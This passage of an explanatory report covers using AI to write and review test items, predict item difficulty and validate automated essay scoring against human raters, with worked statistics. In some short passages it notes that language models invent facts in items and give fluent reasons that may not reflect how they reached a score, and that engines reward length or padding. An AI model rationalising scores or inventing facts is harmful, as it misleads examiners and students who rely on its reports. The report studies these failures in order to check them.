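- For missing words, software first decides which words to remove, considering how predictable each one is, its grammar and meaning, and its distance from other gaps. It then takes distractors from the words that the model ranks as less likely in that position. In "The committee ___ the proposal", both "approved" and "rejected" are likely, so using one as a distractor for the other would create two right answers.
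- For comprehension questions, the model writes both questions and answers, and software discards those that are extremely long or short or fit the passage poorly. Test takers answer by highlighting text, so this type needs no distractors.

These statistical measures all gauge plausibility but cannot show that a distractor is wrong, so a person still has to try to defend each one as a correct answer.

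### Two human reviews

The fifth step is human review. In the item quality review, subject experts edit the text, listen to any audio, and judge whether the questions test the intended skills. In the fairness and bias review, two or three people, chosen by Duolingo for their varied backgrounds, edit items with problems or exclude them if the problems are too extensive.

Reviewing AI-generated questions is mostly the same as reviewing questions by human writers. The main addition is checking for invented facts, which Burstein and colleagues consider unlikely in human-written items. A reviewer needs to look up every name, date, number and causal claim in an outside source. The model is good at writing plausible text, so reading for plausibility will not catch an invented experiment or date.

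Duolingo's own documents differ on which review includes fact-checking. Naismith and colleagues put it in the quality review, while Burstein and colleagues put it in the fairness review. Checking twice would be harmless, but if each team thinks the other is responsible, a false statement could get through. A developer should explicitly assign fact-checking to one review.

Duolingo also checks the reviewers. Its platform mixes training items into their ordinary work, gives them feedback, and records how long they take, how much they review and how often they agree with each other. These records can reveal a reviewer who approves everything quickly.

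In the sixth step, the developer uses reviewers' findings to improve the prompts, automatic filters and review guidelines. The developer also uses surveys of what test takers want to read about and statistics from the live test. If those statistics suggest that an item disadvantages a group, the item can go back to the fairness reviewers. This step saves the most work over time. If reviewers keep rejecting passages for the same kind of invented statistic, changing the prompt takes less work than rejecting another hundred.

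### Estimating difficulty before anyone answers

An item that passes review still needs calibration, usually through field testing. Developers place new questions in live tests without scoring them, then fit a statistical model to the answers, as *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) describes. Sharpnack and Lo (2026) write in *Learning Item Embeddings and Hyperparameters for IRT Calibration via Monte Carlo EM* that a high-stakes test often requires hundreds of answers per item. Sharpnack and Lo, who both work at Duolingo, point out that test takers spend time on questions that do not count and may not try as hard on them, and that trying out items on a public practice test exposes the items. Reviewing the results can take several months or even a year.

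Sharpnack and Lo used AI to predict difficulty from the question alone for two vocabulary tasks, deciding whether a word is real and completing a partly hidden word in a passage. For the second task, software measured 15 features, such as the word's length and how common it is in different kinds of writing. A small neural network reduced these to six numbers and used them to predict how hard each question was and how sharply it separated stronger from weaker test takers.

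Checking such predictions requires withholding whole items from the software. Sharpnack and Lo trained their network on 468 of the 585 hidden-word items, then used it to predict 1,000 real answers to each of the other 117. If they had withheld only some of the answers to each item, the software could have learned an item's difficulty from the rest, which it cannot do with a new question. They scored the predictions by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the software assigned to the actual outcome. Perfect predictions score 0, and always predicting 50% scores 0.69.

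The small network matched or outperformed larger ones. Adding measurements from a language model made the predictions worse, because there were too few items to learn from. The answers came from the free practice test, so the real exam might give different results.

Longer questions are harder to predict. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, used 667 retired questions from the US medical licensing exam and 528 from the exam for physician assistants. Walker and Jiang work for the organisation that runs the latter. Six language models compared pairs of questions and chose the one that candidates would find harder. Each question appeared in at least 40 pairs, and the models saw each pair in both orders to reveal any preference for whichever came first. The results then went into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every question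 i a difficulty score d:

P(i judged harder than j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(d_i − d_j))

This is the item response formula with a second question in place of the test taker. The best judge, Google's Gemma 4, chose correctly in about 64% of pairs, and in more than 80% when the real difficulties were furthest apart. The researchers combined its scores with simple features, such as question length, and with signals from models that answered the questions. On questions kept back for testing, the best combinations' rank correlations with real difficulty were 0.447 for the medical licensing exam and 0.494 for the physician assistants' exam. The winning team in a 2024 competition on the same licensing questions reached about 0.25.

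That is real progress, but the remaining errors are large. On the physician assistants' exam, even the best method had a typical error (root mean square error) of about one unit of difficulty. An error that large was enough to mark people down unfairly in the earlier calibration example.

Newer models are not always better at judging how difficult a question is. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) asked language models to label reading and writing questions from a college admissions test as easy, medium or hard. They measured agreement with the real levels by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On 217 questions kept for testing, the best language model, GPT-4.1, scored 0.578 with its randomness turned off and 0.447 at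 its default setting. ConvBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on about a thousand labelled questions, scored 0.625.

The newer GPT-5.4 scored only 0.197. It labelled 62 of the 65 hard questions easy or medium, probably because a very capable model has trouble recognising what students find difficult. Yet its labels had a rank correlation of 0.404 with the real levels, so the order was partly right even though nearly all the ratings were too low. *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs* (2026) found the same combination of usable rankings and systematic bias on ENEM, Brazil's national exam for university entry. A developer can correct part of the bias by giving some of the questions to real students and shifting the whole scale to fit the results, but testing with real students is still necessary. *Reconstructing Item Characteristic Curves using Fine-Tuned Large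 Language Models* (2026) also concludes that these methods suit low-stakes pretesting and cannot yet replace human pretesting in formal exams.

Duolingo has nevertheless stopped pretesting some of its vocabulary items. *S2A3* (Sharpnack, Tsigler and colleagues, 2026) describes how new items go straight into the live test and count for less until the company has enough answers to be sure of their difficulty, b. The software averages the chance of a correct answer over all the values b might have, rather than using a single value.

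If an item's difficulty is known to be 0, a person whose ability is one unit above it has a 73% chance of answering correctly, and a person one unit below it has a 27% chance. A right answer is therefore 2.7 times as likely to come from the stronger person. If the software can only narrow the difficulty to −2 or 2, each equally likely, the same two people's average chances are 61% and 39%. A right answer is then just 1.6 times as likely to come from the stronger person, so it moves the score less.

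In 100,000 simulated sessions, scores from the two vocabulary tasks had correlations of about 0.88 and 0.90 with the test takers' true abilities. Sending uncertain items to more people to learn about them faster reduced accuracy very little. But the simulation took its "true" difficulties from the system's own estimates, so it shows that the method works if those estimates are sound, but not what happens if predictions for new items are consistently too low, the error that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-5.4. Duolingo's *What if new test items didn't need to wait?* adds that the company has introduced tens of thousands of vocabulary items this way, starting with a single item type and monitoring the live results. Lorié and Dadey's view that predictions cannot replace students' answers still holds for other kinds of question. Even Duolingo's method only gives an item less weight until the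 answers arrive, and it handles only questions with right or wrong answers.

### How AI-written questions perform

Some of the best evidence from a live exam comes from a Swiss study, *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026). It compared questions in the national exam for doctors specialising in obstetrics and gynaecology, which 304 candidates took. GPT-4o drafted 90 questions, and the researchers kept 45 after screening. A board of about 15 specialists, who did not know which questions AI had written, approved 23 of these, or 26% of the original drafts. The board also approved 15 of the 25 questions (60%) that eight specialists had written in a workshop. The exam committee allowed only 12 AI questions into the exam and chose them for quality and a spread of topics.

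Candidates answered the AI questions correctly 84.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the new human-written questions and 69.4% for older questions from the exam's stock. The AI questions separated strong from weak candidates (discrimination) about as well as the others, and including them did not significantly change the exam's reliability. However, more of the AI questions had no working distractor, meaning a wrong option that at least 5% of candidates chose. Easy questions waste some of the exam's time because they give less information about each candidate. Among questions that discriminate equally well, this information is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the candidate's chance of answering correctly. P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.13 when P is 85%.

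The largest study, *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), had more favourable results. Isley, Gilbert and colleagues gave ten-question tests to 1,686 students in 91 American college classes. In 71 classes, the questions came from OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the course materials and repeatedly wrote, judged and rewrote questions. The other 20 classes, all in statistics, answered questions from an Advanced Placement practice exam, a standardised test for high school students. A shared pre-test placed all the students on the same ability scale. The AI questions were somewhat easier on average and slightly better at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones.

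The comparison has weaknesses. The study did not assign the tests at random, the classes studied different subjects, and some students took the tests as homework. The prompts also included five questions from the same practice exam as examples of good work. The result is still impressive for questions that a model judged itself. It came from the kind of classroom test where a weak question does limited harm.

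Smaller studies disagree about discrimination:

- *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education* tested 159 medical students. It found that 56% of the AI questions fell below the usual minimum for discrimination, against 26% of the human ones.
- *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions* found that AI questions were significantly easier but discriminated about as well.
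- *Fine-Tuned Large Language Models for Generating Multiple-Choice Questions in Anesthesiology* found almost no difference between 15 AI and 14 faculty questions. But both sets discriminated poorly, and the researchers had already dropped a faculty question with a strongly negative result.
- *From Model to Classroom* (2025), on Portuguese, found no significant differences in difficulty or discrimination, though students picked the wrong options more often when people had written them.

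Together, the studies suggest that AI-written questions tend to be a little too easy, mainly because their wrong options are less tempting. The studies differed so much in the model, the prompt and the amount of human editing that a developer could not rely on any of their figures for its own test and would have to repeat the comparison with its own items.

### How production goes wrong

*Flawed items pass review.* In the paediatric study, three AI questions had negative discrimination, meaning that students who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to get them wrong. This often happens because the official answer is wrong or a second option is defensible. Human-written items can also pass review with flaws. In the Swiss exam, the organisers threw out five of the 94 older questions afterwards for factual or formal faults, even though the board had approved all of them. Developers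 therefore also need to check items using statistics from real answers, and should be ready to remove an item and rescore the test.

Reviewers cannot rely on recognizing AI-written questions to decide which ones need extra care. In *Can AI Write MCQs?*, nurse educators correctly identified whether a person or AI had written a question 51.4% of the time, which is close to chance. Telling reviewers the origin would prompt them to check for invented facts but could also bias them. The Swiss team handled this well by screening the AI drafts first, then sending those that passed to a board that did not know their origin.

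*Volume overwhelms reviewers.* Software can write a thousand passages quickly, but people still have to read them. If one quality reviewer and three fairness reviewers each spend ten minutes on every passage, a thousand passages take about 670 hours, or nearly 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. Reviewers may be tempted to read faster or trust the filters. Naismith and colleagues' description of the review does not give a rejection rate, which would help outsiders judge whether reviewers are still finding problems. A developer can protect the review by limiting the number of items to what reviewers have time to read, and by planting flawed items to see how many they catch.

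*Topics are too narrow.* The Swiss researchers first gave GPT-4o only the broad subject, and its 45 questions missed some of the topics they wanted. Asking for specific topics helped, but the model could not produce suitable questions on sexual medicine and produced few on emergencies, infections and pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. Part of the cause was that the researchers did not want to give the confidential exam plan to an outside company's model. Running a model on the developer's own computers would remove that obstacle, and Xiong and colleagues recommend locally run models for difficulty prediction for the same reason. With any model, someone has to count approved items by topic, because reviewers who look at items one at a time will not notice a shortage in one area.

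*Questions do not match the curriculum.* This matters most for school tests like STAAR, which are supposed to measure what the state requires schools to teach. Giving the model the course materials helps but does not solve the problem. In the college study, one question asked what mistake would get a lab report returned ungraded, which tested the course rules rather than biochemistry. The AI judge rejected that question, but the final tests consisted of the ten questions it rated hardest, and these might leave out half the course even if each one fit it.

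There is little direct evidence on how well AI-written questions match the curriculum. In *Can students identify AI?*, medical students at Saarland University in Germany saw no difference in curriculum match between AI questions and national licensing exam questions. But people had reviewed and edited the AI questions, and students could judge only the questions they saw, not which topics were missing. A state would learn more by asking teachers who had no part in writing the prompts to match every question on the finished test to the curriculum and list any topics the test misses.

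## Checking AI scores against human raters

Essays and spoken answers take judgement to score, unlike multiple-choice answers, which need only a key. Before anyone's result depends on software scores, the developer has to show that they can replace those of trained raters. Most of the published evidence consists of agreement statistics, which measure how closely the software's scores match human ones. According to Ofqual, these statistics are often the only evidence a developer offers, and they cannot establish validity on their own.

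### Approving an engine before use

The procedure has six steps.

1. *Write the rubric.* A rubric is a scoring guide that describes what an answer looks like at each score. Duolingo's experts based theirs on the Common European Framework of Reference, as Burstein and colleagues describe.
2. *Train the raters.* Once specialists have picked sample answers for every score, a job called range-finding, raters practise on further answers whose scores the specialists have already settled. Anyone who strays too far from those scores needs more training.
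3. *Have two people score the same sample.* Neither sees the other's score or the engine's. The second score can cover a random part of the answers. In data from an English exam for schoolchildren that Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, analysed, 568 of 11,532 test takers had a second human rating.
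4. *Hold out a test set.* Before any training, the developer sets some answers aside at random. The engine learns from the rest, or, if the developer is prompting a language model, the rest serve for adjusting the prompt. Nobody tries the engine on the held-out answers until the final check, because a prompt that someone has rewritten until it did well on them will look better than it is.
5. *Compare engine with human and human with human.* Both comparisons should use the same answers, and the developer should look at each question and each criterion separately.
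6. *Freeze what passed.* Approval covers one version of the engine, with one prompt, one group of settings and one rounding rule. If any of these changes, the developer repeats the comparison.

The test set should come from a sitting like the real one, in which students know that software will read their essays. Those students may focus on what they think the software can measure, so an engine can score their essays less accurately than essays written for teachers. Ofqual's January 2026 paper repeats this warning from earlier researchers, who complained that the field had largely ignored the problem.

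AI scores are harder to check on new questions. Exam boards in England rarely reuse questions or try them out first, so there are usually no scored answers to check the engine against before the exam. An engine that scored answers to last year's questions accurately may do badly on this year's. Some researchers whom Ofqual cites want a new comparison with human marks for every exam, though they admit that this would remove much of the saving from automated marking.

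### Three statistics and 100 essays

Suppose that a rater and an engine each score 100 essays from 0 to 2.

| | Engine gives 0 | Engine gives 1 | Engine gives 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater gives 0 | 22 | 8 | 0 | 30 |
| Rater gives 1 | 6 | 38 | 6 | 50 |
| Rater gives 2 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Total | 28 | 54 | 18 | 100 |

*Exact agreement* is the share of essays with identical scores, here 22 + 38 + 12 out of 100, or 72%. It is easy to understand but hard to compare between tests, because it rises when the scale has few points or when most essays deserve the same score. If the engine had assigned its 28 zeros, 54 ones and 18 twos at random, it would still have matched the rater on about 39 essays.

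*Quadratic weighted kappa* (QWK) allows for chance and for the size of each miss:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i, j)

Here i is the human score, j is the engine's score, and O(i, j) is the number of essays with that pair of scores. E(i, j) is the number expected by chance, which is the row total times the column total, divided by 100. A one-point mismatch counts 1 and a two-point mismatch counts 4. All 28 mismatches are by one point, so the top sum is 28. For the bottom sum, the number of essays expected by chance to have a human 0 and an engine 2 is 30 × 18 / 100 = 5.4. These count 4 each and add 21.6. The other five mismatched pairs of scores bring the total to 94. QWK is therefore 1 − 28/94, or about 0.70.

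The *standardised mean difference* (SMD) is the engine's average score minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the human scores. Both averages here are 0.90, so the SMD is 0. With the human standard deviation of 0.70, an engine that averaged 1.00 would have an SMD of 0.14.

The standardized mean difference (SMD) is 0 even though 28 students get a different score from the one the rater would have given, because 14 gain a point and 14 lose one. Strong writers fare worst, with the engine giving a 1 to 8 of the 20 essays that the rater scored 2. If students needed a 2 to pass, the engine would fail those 8 students and pass 6 whom the rater would have failed.

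One more essay with a one-point miss would take the QWK below 0.70, and with only 100 essays it could easily have come out anywhere between about 0.6 and 0.8. A developer needs many more essays, especially at the scores that few students get.

### Where the thresholds come from

The 0.70 in common use goes back to three ETS researchers. In 2012 Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published guidelines for using an engine to complement human scoring in high-stakes tests. Casabianca and colleagues, also at ETS, restate the numerical criteria:

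- a QWK or correlation of at least 0.70 between engine and human scores;
- a QWK less than 0.10 below the one that two human raters reach with each other;
- an SMD of less than 0.15 in either direction.

The 0.70 threshold is a convention. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so an engine at that level accounts for about half of the variation in scores. The threshold isn't based on how much a wrong score would harm a student.

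The engine's scores on the 100 essays meet the limits for QWK and SMD. Checking the limit on the drop from human agreement requires a second human rater. The engine would meet it if the two raters reached a QWK of 0.75 on the same essays, but not if they reached 0.85. The limits were meant for an engine that works alongside human raters. Ofqual notes that Williamson and colleagues thought stricter limits might be advisable for an engine that scores alone.

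Casabianca and colleagues reported in 2023 that all three criteria were in wide use. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025), a synthesis of published studies, still takes 0.70 as the preferred minimum. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* uses exact agreement, QWK and SMD. *Machines Imitating Humans*, from the US education research organisation WestEd, gives a tighter SMD limit of 0.10 as an example and recommends that developers check each group of students separately. ETS's 2022 scoring guidance, as summarised by Ofqual, gives no single threshold and instructs developers to set and justify one for their own test, considering how people will use the scores and what harm could follow.

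An automated scoring engine can meet agreement thresholds on average but miss them on individual questions. *NZCER review of NZQA's internal Automated Text Scoring (ATS) Model Performance* (Dong, Darr and Lawes, 2026) compared human marks on about 37,500 essays with those from an engine that New Zealand's qualifications authority built to mark a literacy exam. The essays answered four questions, and each received a mark from 1 to 4 on four criteria. On average, exact agreement was 80%, quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) was 0.717 and the standardized mean difference (SMD) was −0.12, within the thresholds of 0.70 for QWK and ±0.15 for SMD. But of the 16 combinations of question and criterion, seven had a QWK below 0.70 and four had an SMD beyond ±0.15. On one question, the engine's average mark for content was 2.60 and the human average was 2.88, an SMD of −0.45.

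The review also concludes that the engine agrees with people more closely than two people usually agree with each other, which is a QWK of about 0.6. That figure comes from earlier research and from 3,821 essays that two people marked for a different test, so the two levels of agreement were measured on different essays. People had marked only the essays near the pass boundary, where an error matters most, so there is little evidence about very strong and very weak writers.

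The engine gives marks to two decimal places, and the choice of how to round them is easy to overlook. By default, the programming languages Python and R round 2.5 down to 2 but 3.5 up to 4. Dong and colleagues rounded every half up, because the default can shift the distribution of marks and treat students unfairly.

### What agreement leaves out

Agreement statistics treat the human score as correct, but raters make mistakes. ETS lists several kinds. A rater may let one feature of an essay affect the judgement of the whole (the halo effect), score an essay differently because of the ones just before it, hold a fixed impression of some group of students, or apply the criteria differently over time (drift).

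Errors in human scores limit the QWK that any engine can reach. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, treats each human score as a true score (the average that a very large pool of raters would give) plus a random error. Even an engine that predicted every true score perfectly could reach a QWK of only about √ρ, where ρ is the reliability of the human scores it is compared with.

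Uto simulated 1,000 essays on a scale from 0 to 10, scored by two raters whose errors had a standard deviation of two points. The raters agreed with each other at a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.68. Measured against the average of their two scores, an engine as error-prone as a single rater would reach about 0.75, and a perfect engine would reach 0.89. An engine that reached 0.70 against the average would therefore exceed the raters' agreement with each other but still be less accurate than a single rater. Developers who say that their engine agrees with people better than people agree with each other should check whether they compared it with single or averaged human scores.

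Casabianca and colleagues explored a statistic that measures accuracy against the true score directly, the proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE):

PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) / (variance of the true scores)

An engine that gave everyone the average score would have a PRMSE of 0, and a perfect engine would have a PRMSE of 1. On one task, in which pupils described a picture for up to two points, two raters' scores correlated at 0.82 and the engine's PRMSE was 0.986. By the same formula, a single rater would reach about 0.78, so on this simple task the engine was better than a single rater at predicting the score that raters in general would have given.

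PRMSE has no accepted minimum, and estimating it requires some answers with two human scores. The ETS researchers found an item with a PRMSE of only 0.25, although the usual statistics, a QWK of 0.86 and an SMD of 0.01, would have given a developer no reason to investigate. The sample of answers with two scores is probably part of the cause, because PRMSE and QWK could hardly differ that much if they came from the same answers and ratings.

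Even the true score is only what raters tend to give. If most raters favor long essays, long essays get higher true scores, and an engine that relies on length, as Project Essay Grader did, will agree with the raters. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), which compares 18 language models with human raters, reports a rank correlation of 0.73 between the human scores and essay length. A program that only counted words could therefore come close to the 0.70 threshold if its scores were adjusted to match the raters' average and spread.

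*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) simulates 120 learners of English who each write a message asking a professor for more time. The data are designed so that the language models' scores rise with message length and the human scores do not. The combined model score still meets the usual thresholds for agreement with human scores, and only a separate check on length exposes the flaw.

Ofqual uses Williamson's 2013 distinction between claims that a scoring engine predicts, complements, replicates or improves on human scores. Agreement alone supports only the claim of prediction. To claim more, a developer needs a specialist review of what the engine measures, comparisons with other tests and later grades, and trials with trick essays, such as ones that repeat a paragraph several times or put their words in random order. Research that Ofqual cites found that engines built on BERT, an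 early Google language model, were more likely than an older engine to overrate shuffled, nonsensical or off-topic essays.

LANGUAGECERT is publishing its evidence in phases. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports the first, which tests whether the engine is coherent, reliable and agrees closely enough with trained examiners to justify the next phase. It used two writing tasks by each of 2,394 test takers, scored on four criteria. Publishing the phases separately makes it harder to present good agreement with examiners as all the evidence needed.

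### Explaining a single score

The most direct way to find out whether an engine counts words is to look at how it reached a score. Ofqual compares four types of engine, which differ greatly in how far their scoring can be inspected.

| Type of engine | Can an expert trace a score? | Same answer, same score? | Who controls the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features chosen by people, with weights learned from human scores | Yes | Yes | The developer |
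| Neural network trained from scratch on human scores | No | Yes | The developer |
| Language model with extra training on human scores | No | Not always | The developer, for the extra training only |
| Prompted language model | No | Not always | The model's owner |

Scoring engines that use chosen features usually multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results, as Barkaoui and Woodworth explain. If vocabulary has a weight of 0.3 and an essay is two units above average on it, vocabulary adds 0.6 points to the score. Specialists can then judge whether each feature is part of what the test is meant to measure and whether its weight is sensible.

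Some engines combine features in ways that a list of weights cannot describe. For example, rare words might raise a long essay's score more than a short one's. To handle this, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. It starts from the engine's average score, adds the essay's features one at a time in every possible order, and credits each feature with its average effect on the score.

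An engine might use two features, vocabulary and length, and have an average score of 3.0. For a particular essay, it would predict 3.6 from vocabulary alone, 3.8 from length alone, and 4.8 from both. If vocabulary comes first, it adds 0.6 and length then adds 1.2. If length comes first, it adds 0.8 and vocabulary then adds 1.0. Across the two orders, vocabulary adds an average of 0.8 and length an average of 1.0, which together make up the gap between 3.0 and 4.8. The student can see that length helped more than vocabulary. If the same pattern held across thousands of essays, the developer would know that the engine relies too much on length.

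SHAP shows how much each feature influences an engine's scores, but specialists still have to decide whether the feature should have that influence. When features overlap, SHAP divides the influence between them somewhat arbitrarily. For instance, long essays contain more rare words, so some of the influence could be assigned to either length or rare words. SHAP also needs real answers to analyse, so specialists cannot use it to approve an engine for a question that nobody has answered yet.

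Prompted language models do not score essays from a list of features. A developer can apply SHAP to the words of the essay, hiding some of them and recording how the score changes, but this gives a number for each word, and the quality of an argument depends on more than single words. Ofqual cites Lottridge and colleagues, who study automated scoring and judged in 2024 that such values could not yet explain AI scores satisfactorily. Many explanation methods also rely on a second model, which may misrepresent how the scoring model works.

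Asking the language model for its reasons is easier but less trustworthy. The model can write a fluent paragraph about organisation and evidence whether or not these affected the score. Naismith and colleagues warned in 2023 that GPT-4's written reasons may not reflect how it reached its ratings, and could rationalise a score that came from a biased feature. The reasons may still be useful as feedback, as long as nobody treats them as evidence that the scores are valid.

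In England, the lack of explanation also matters for regulation, because Ofqual's rules require marking to take account of all the evidence a student is allowed to submit. Ofqual notes that if no one can inspect an engine, an exam board could not tell without further research whether the mark came from the whole answer or only the first half.

Developers can reduce the problem by using neural networks to rate concepts that people understand, such as clarity of argument, and a simple formula to turn those ratings into a score. They can also settle for a partial explanation. Ferrara and Qunbar proposed in 2022 that scoring should count as valid if "significant portions" of an engine's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and its scores are at least as accurate as human ones. Ofqual finds this achievable but objects that nobody has defined "significant portions".

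A simpler test works on any engine, including one whose workings no one can inspect. The developer changes one thing in an essay, such as adding ten spelling mistakes or a paragraph of padding, and has the engine score it again. If padding raises the score, the engine has a fault.

### How language models score essays

The 2025 synthesis *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* finds that agreement varies substantially across studies and suggests several causes. The studies used different tasks, rubrics and statistics, and some of their human ratings may have been poor. Computer scientists may also report their best result, while researchers in education and language are more likely to report all their results. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) concludes that agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution,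 so a good result at one university is weak evidence for another.

**Compression.** Language models tend to avoid the ends of the scale. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* tested models without training them on scored essays. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that people scored 6 and 2.15 to essays that people scored 1. The median model gave a matching top score to only 3% of the 72 essays that people scored 5 or 6, and it gave a 1 to 8% of the 79 essays that people scored 1.

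Some drop is normal, because any group of essays with top marks includes a few that the rater scored too high. That probably explains only a small part of a two-point drop. If a scholarship required a 5, the median model's scores would exclude nearly every student whom the raters would have accepted.

The models put essays in roughly the right order, so a developer could stretch their scores to fit the human scale. Stretching requires a sample of essays with human scores, which removes part of the appeal of a prompted model, and it magnifies the model's errors. Trained engines can also bunch scores too closely together, though to a lesser degree. The New Zealand engine's marks had a standard deviation of 0.64, against 0.74 for the human marks, and it gave some essays a 3 that people had given a 4. Part of the difference in spread may come from comparing the engine's decimals with whole human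 marks.

Some AI models mark more leniently than people and others more harshly, so a developer has to measure the bias of the model it plans to use. Times Higher Education reported in August 2026 on a paper claiming that AI tools typically give higher marks than people do, but *Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that 12 of its 18 models typically gave lower marks. Average bias ran from 0.49 points too low, for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, to 0.28 too high, for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

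The median model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with essay length, compared with 0.73 for the human raters' scores. Of the seven essay questions, the models agreed best with the raters on those where the raters' scores depended least on length. Either the raters gave too much credit for length, or the longer essays had better-developed ideas that the models undervalued. Agreement statistics cannot show which explanation is right, because they count every difference as the model's error.

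Switching off the randomness in a model's output does not guarantee the same score every time, according to research that Ofqual cites. Tate and colleagues found that reducing the randomness made scores more variable for some models and groups of students, but could not explain why. Another study found that a model sometimes returned a punctuation mark instead of a number.

Developers can average the scores from several runs, but they need to know which kinds of variation this removes. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* demonstrates generalizability theory, a method for estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the students' work and how much from the choice of model, the wording of the rubric and the run. In its simulation, three models score each of 120 answers five times with each of four versions of the rubric, producing 7,200 scores. The versions differ only in details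 such as the order of the descriptions. Averaging five runs helps a great deal if most of the unwanted variation comes from the runs, but if it comes from the model, all five runs of that model will have the same bias.

**Changes of model.** An unannounced update to a rented model could change scores in the middle of an exam season. The bias figures suggest how large the change could be. On average, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.04 points below human raters, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from the same family, scored 0.28 points above them. Switching from Flash to Pro would raise average scores by about a third of a point, with no improvement in the students' writing.

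*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered audit, treats such version changes as a fault to measure, along with severity, halo and reliability. Its main data are 6,577 practice essays for Brazil's ENEM exam. Each essay has only one set of human scores, from an online correction service that did not record who gave them. If a model scores these essays lower than the service did, the reason could therefore be that the service was generous. For a firmer comparison, the audit also uses an older collection of essays that two trained raters scored independently.

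Uto notes that studies have found smaller models trained on scored essays still tend to be more accurate than prompted models when there are enough of those essays. Ofqual reports a similar advantage for engines built for a single question. Prompted models are appealing because they can score a new question immediately, but that is also when the developer has the least evidence that the scores are right.

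### Are AI judges as reliable as teachers?

Christodoulou and Wheadon argue that AI judges favour much the same qualities in children's writing as teachers do. Their company uses comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such choices into a scale. Two people pick the same piece about 85% of the time, and the company's AI judges agree with a person 82–83% of the time. The gap is small, but these percentages are not comparable with exact agreement on a rubric, because judges who chose at random would agree on half the pairs.

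The company offers other evidence. When it split schools between AI and human judges, pupils' results in one session predicted their results in the next about equally well with both kinds of judge. In Australian schools, the AI's scores rose quickly in the early years and then more slowly, as earlier research on children's writing would predict. The AI judges agree with each other more than human judges do.

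Simply counting words might produce scores that rise with age and are fairly consistent between sessions, because older children write more and a child who writes a lot in one session will probably write a lot in the next. AI judges that run on the same model share its faults, so their agreement with each other is weak evidence that their scores are right.

Better evidence comes from reading the scripts. After each assessment, Christodoulou looks at the largest disagreements between people and AI, and finds that most come from human mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. She has also looked for ways to trick the AI judges into giving undeserved top marks and found almost none. These findings count in the AI's favor, but she works for the company that sells the AI judging, and checking disagreements can't reveal errors that people and AI share. The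 company still includes human judgements because Christodoulou wants pupils to learn to write in ways that other people appreciate.

Defenders of AI scoring also say that critics hold it to a double standard, since no one can see inside a teacher's head either. Ofqual discusses this argument in its January 2026 paper, citing the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, who consider human decisions about as opaque as those of AI. It also cites a reply by the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure that important human decisions do not depend on one person. Judges work within a system of courts and appeals that exists to catch individual errors, and Ofqual sees a parallel in examiners, who have mark schemes, joint training and monitoring. The reply is convincing when a chatbot marks alone, but weaker when an exam board monitors a scoring engine as closely as its examiners, with regular checks against senior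 markers and a right of appeal.

Ofqual's paper also makes an argument that is harder to answer, based on assessment researcher Paul Newton's observation that the public tolerates random marking errors better than biased ones because random errors favor no one. Replacing many examiners with one engine removes much of the randomness but can introduce a consistent error that affects every student who writes in a certain way. Total error could fall while the results became less fair, and neither QWK nor exact agreement would reveal it.

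Ofqual concludes that current evidence does not support a general case for AI marking in high-stakes qualifications, and that each qualification needs evidence about its own students, questions and construct. Many of the studies it reviews used older models, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, but the 2026 results on compression and bias show that newer models still need to be checked in this way. Ofqual expects AI marking to be more practical where the same kinds of task and candidate recur, because the cost of gathering evidence is then spread over more exams.

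ETS researchers tested GPT-4 on a high-stakes writing test in 2024 and found the evidence too weak to justify reporting its scores without those of a trained engine or human raters. They also warned that a ready-made language model may save less money than developers hope, because it is easy to prompt but its scores are slow and expensive to validate.

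## Human review and rescoring once the test is live

An engine that has passed every check will still give some students the wrong score, so developers have people read some of the answers during the live test. They also need a way to correct mistakes afterwards. Human reading is the expensive part of scoring, so the main decision is which answers people should read. That choice also determines which errors they can find.

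### Ways to combine raters and an engine

The cheapest arrangement is to let the engine score everything and have people re-read a random share. Massachusetts does this for essays in grades 3 to 8 of its state tests, the Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System (MCAS), and people re-read 10% of those essays, according to the state education department's *Scoring Student Answers to Constructed-Response Questions and Essays*. Random re-reading shows how often the engine and raters agree overall, but at this rate it leaves at least nine in ten wrong scores uncorrected.

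In Massachusetts, each grade 10 essay gets one score from a person and a second from the engine. In designs like this, another person usually settles large differences. An exam board can also keep the human mark official and use the engine only to find marks that look out of line, which is compatible with Ofqual's ban on using AI as the sole marker.

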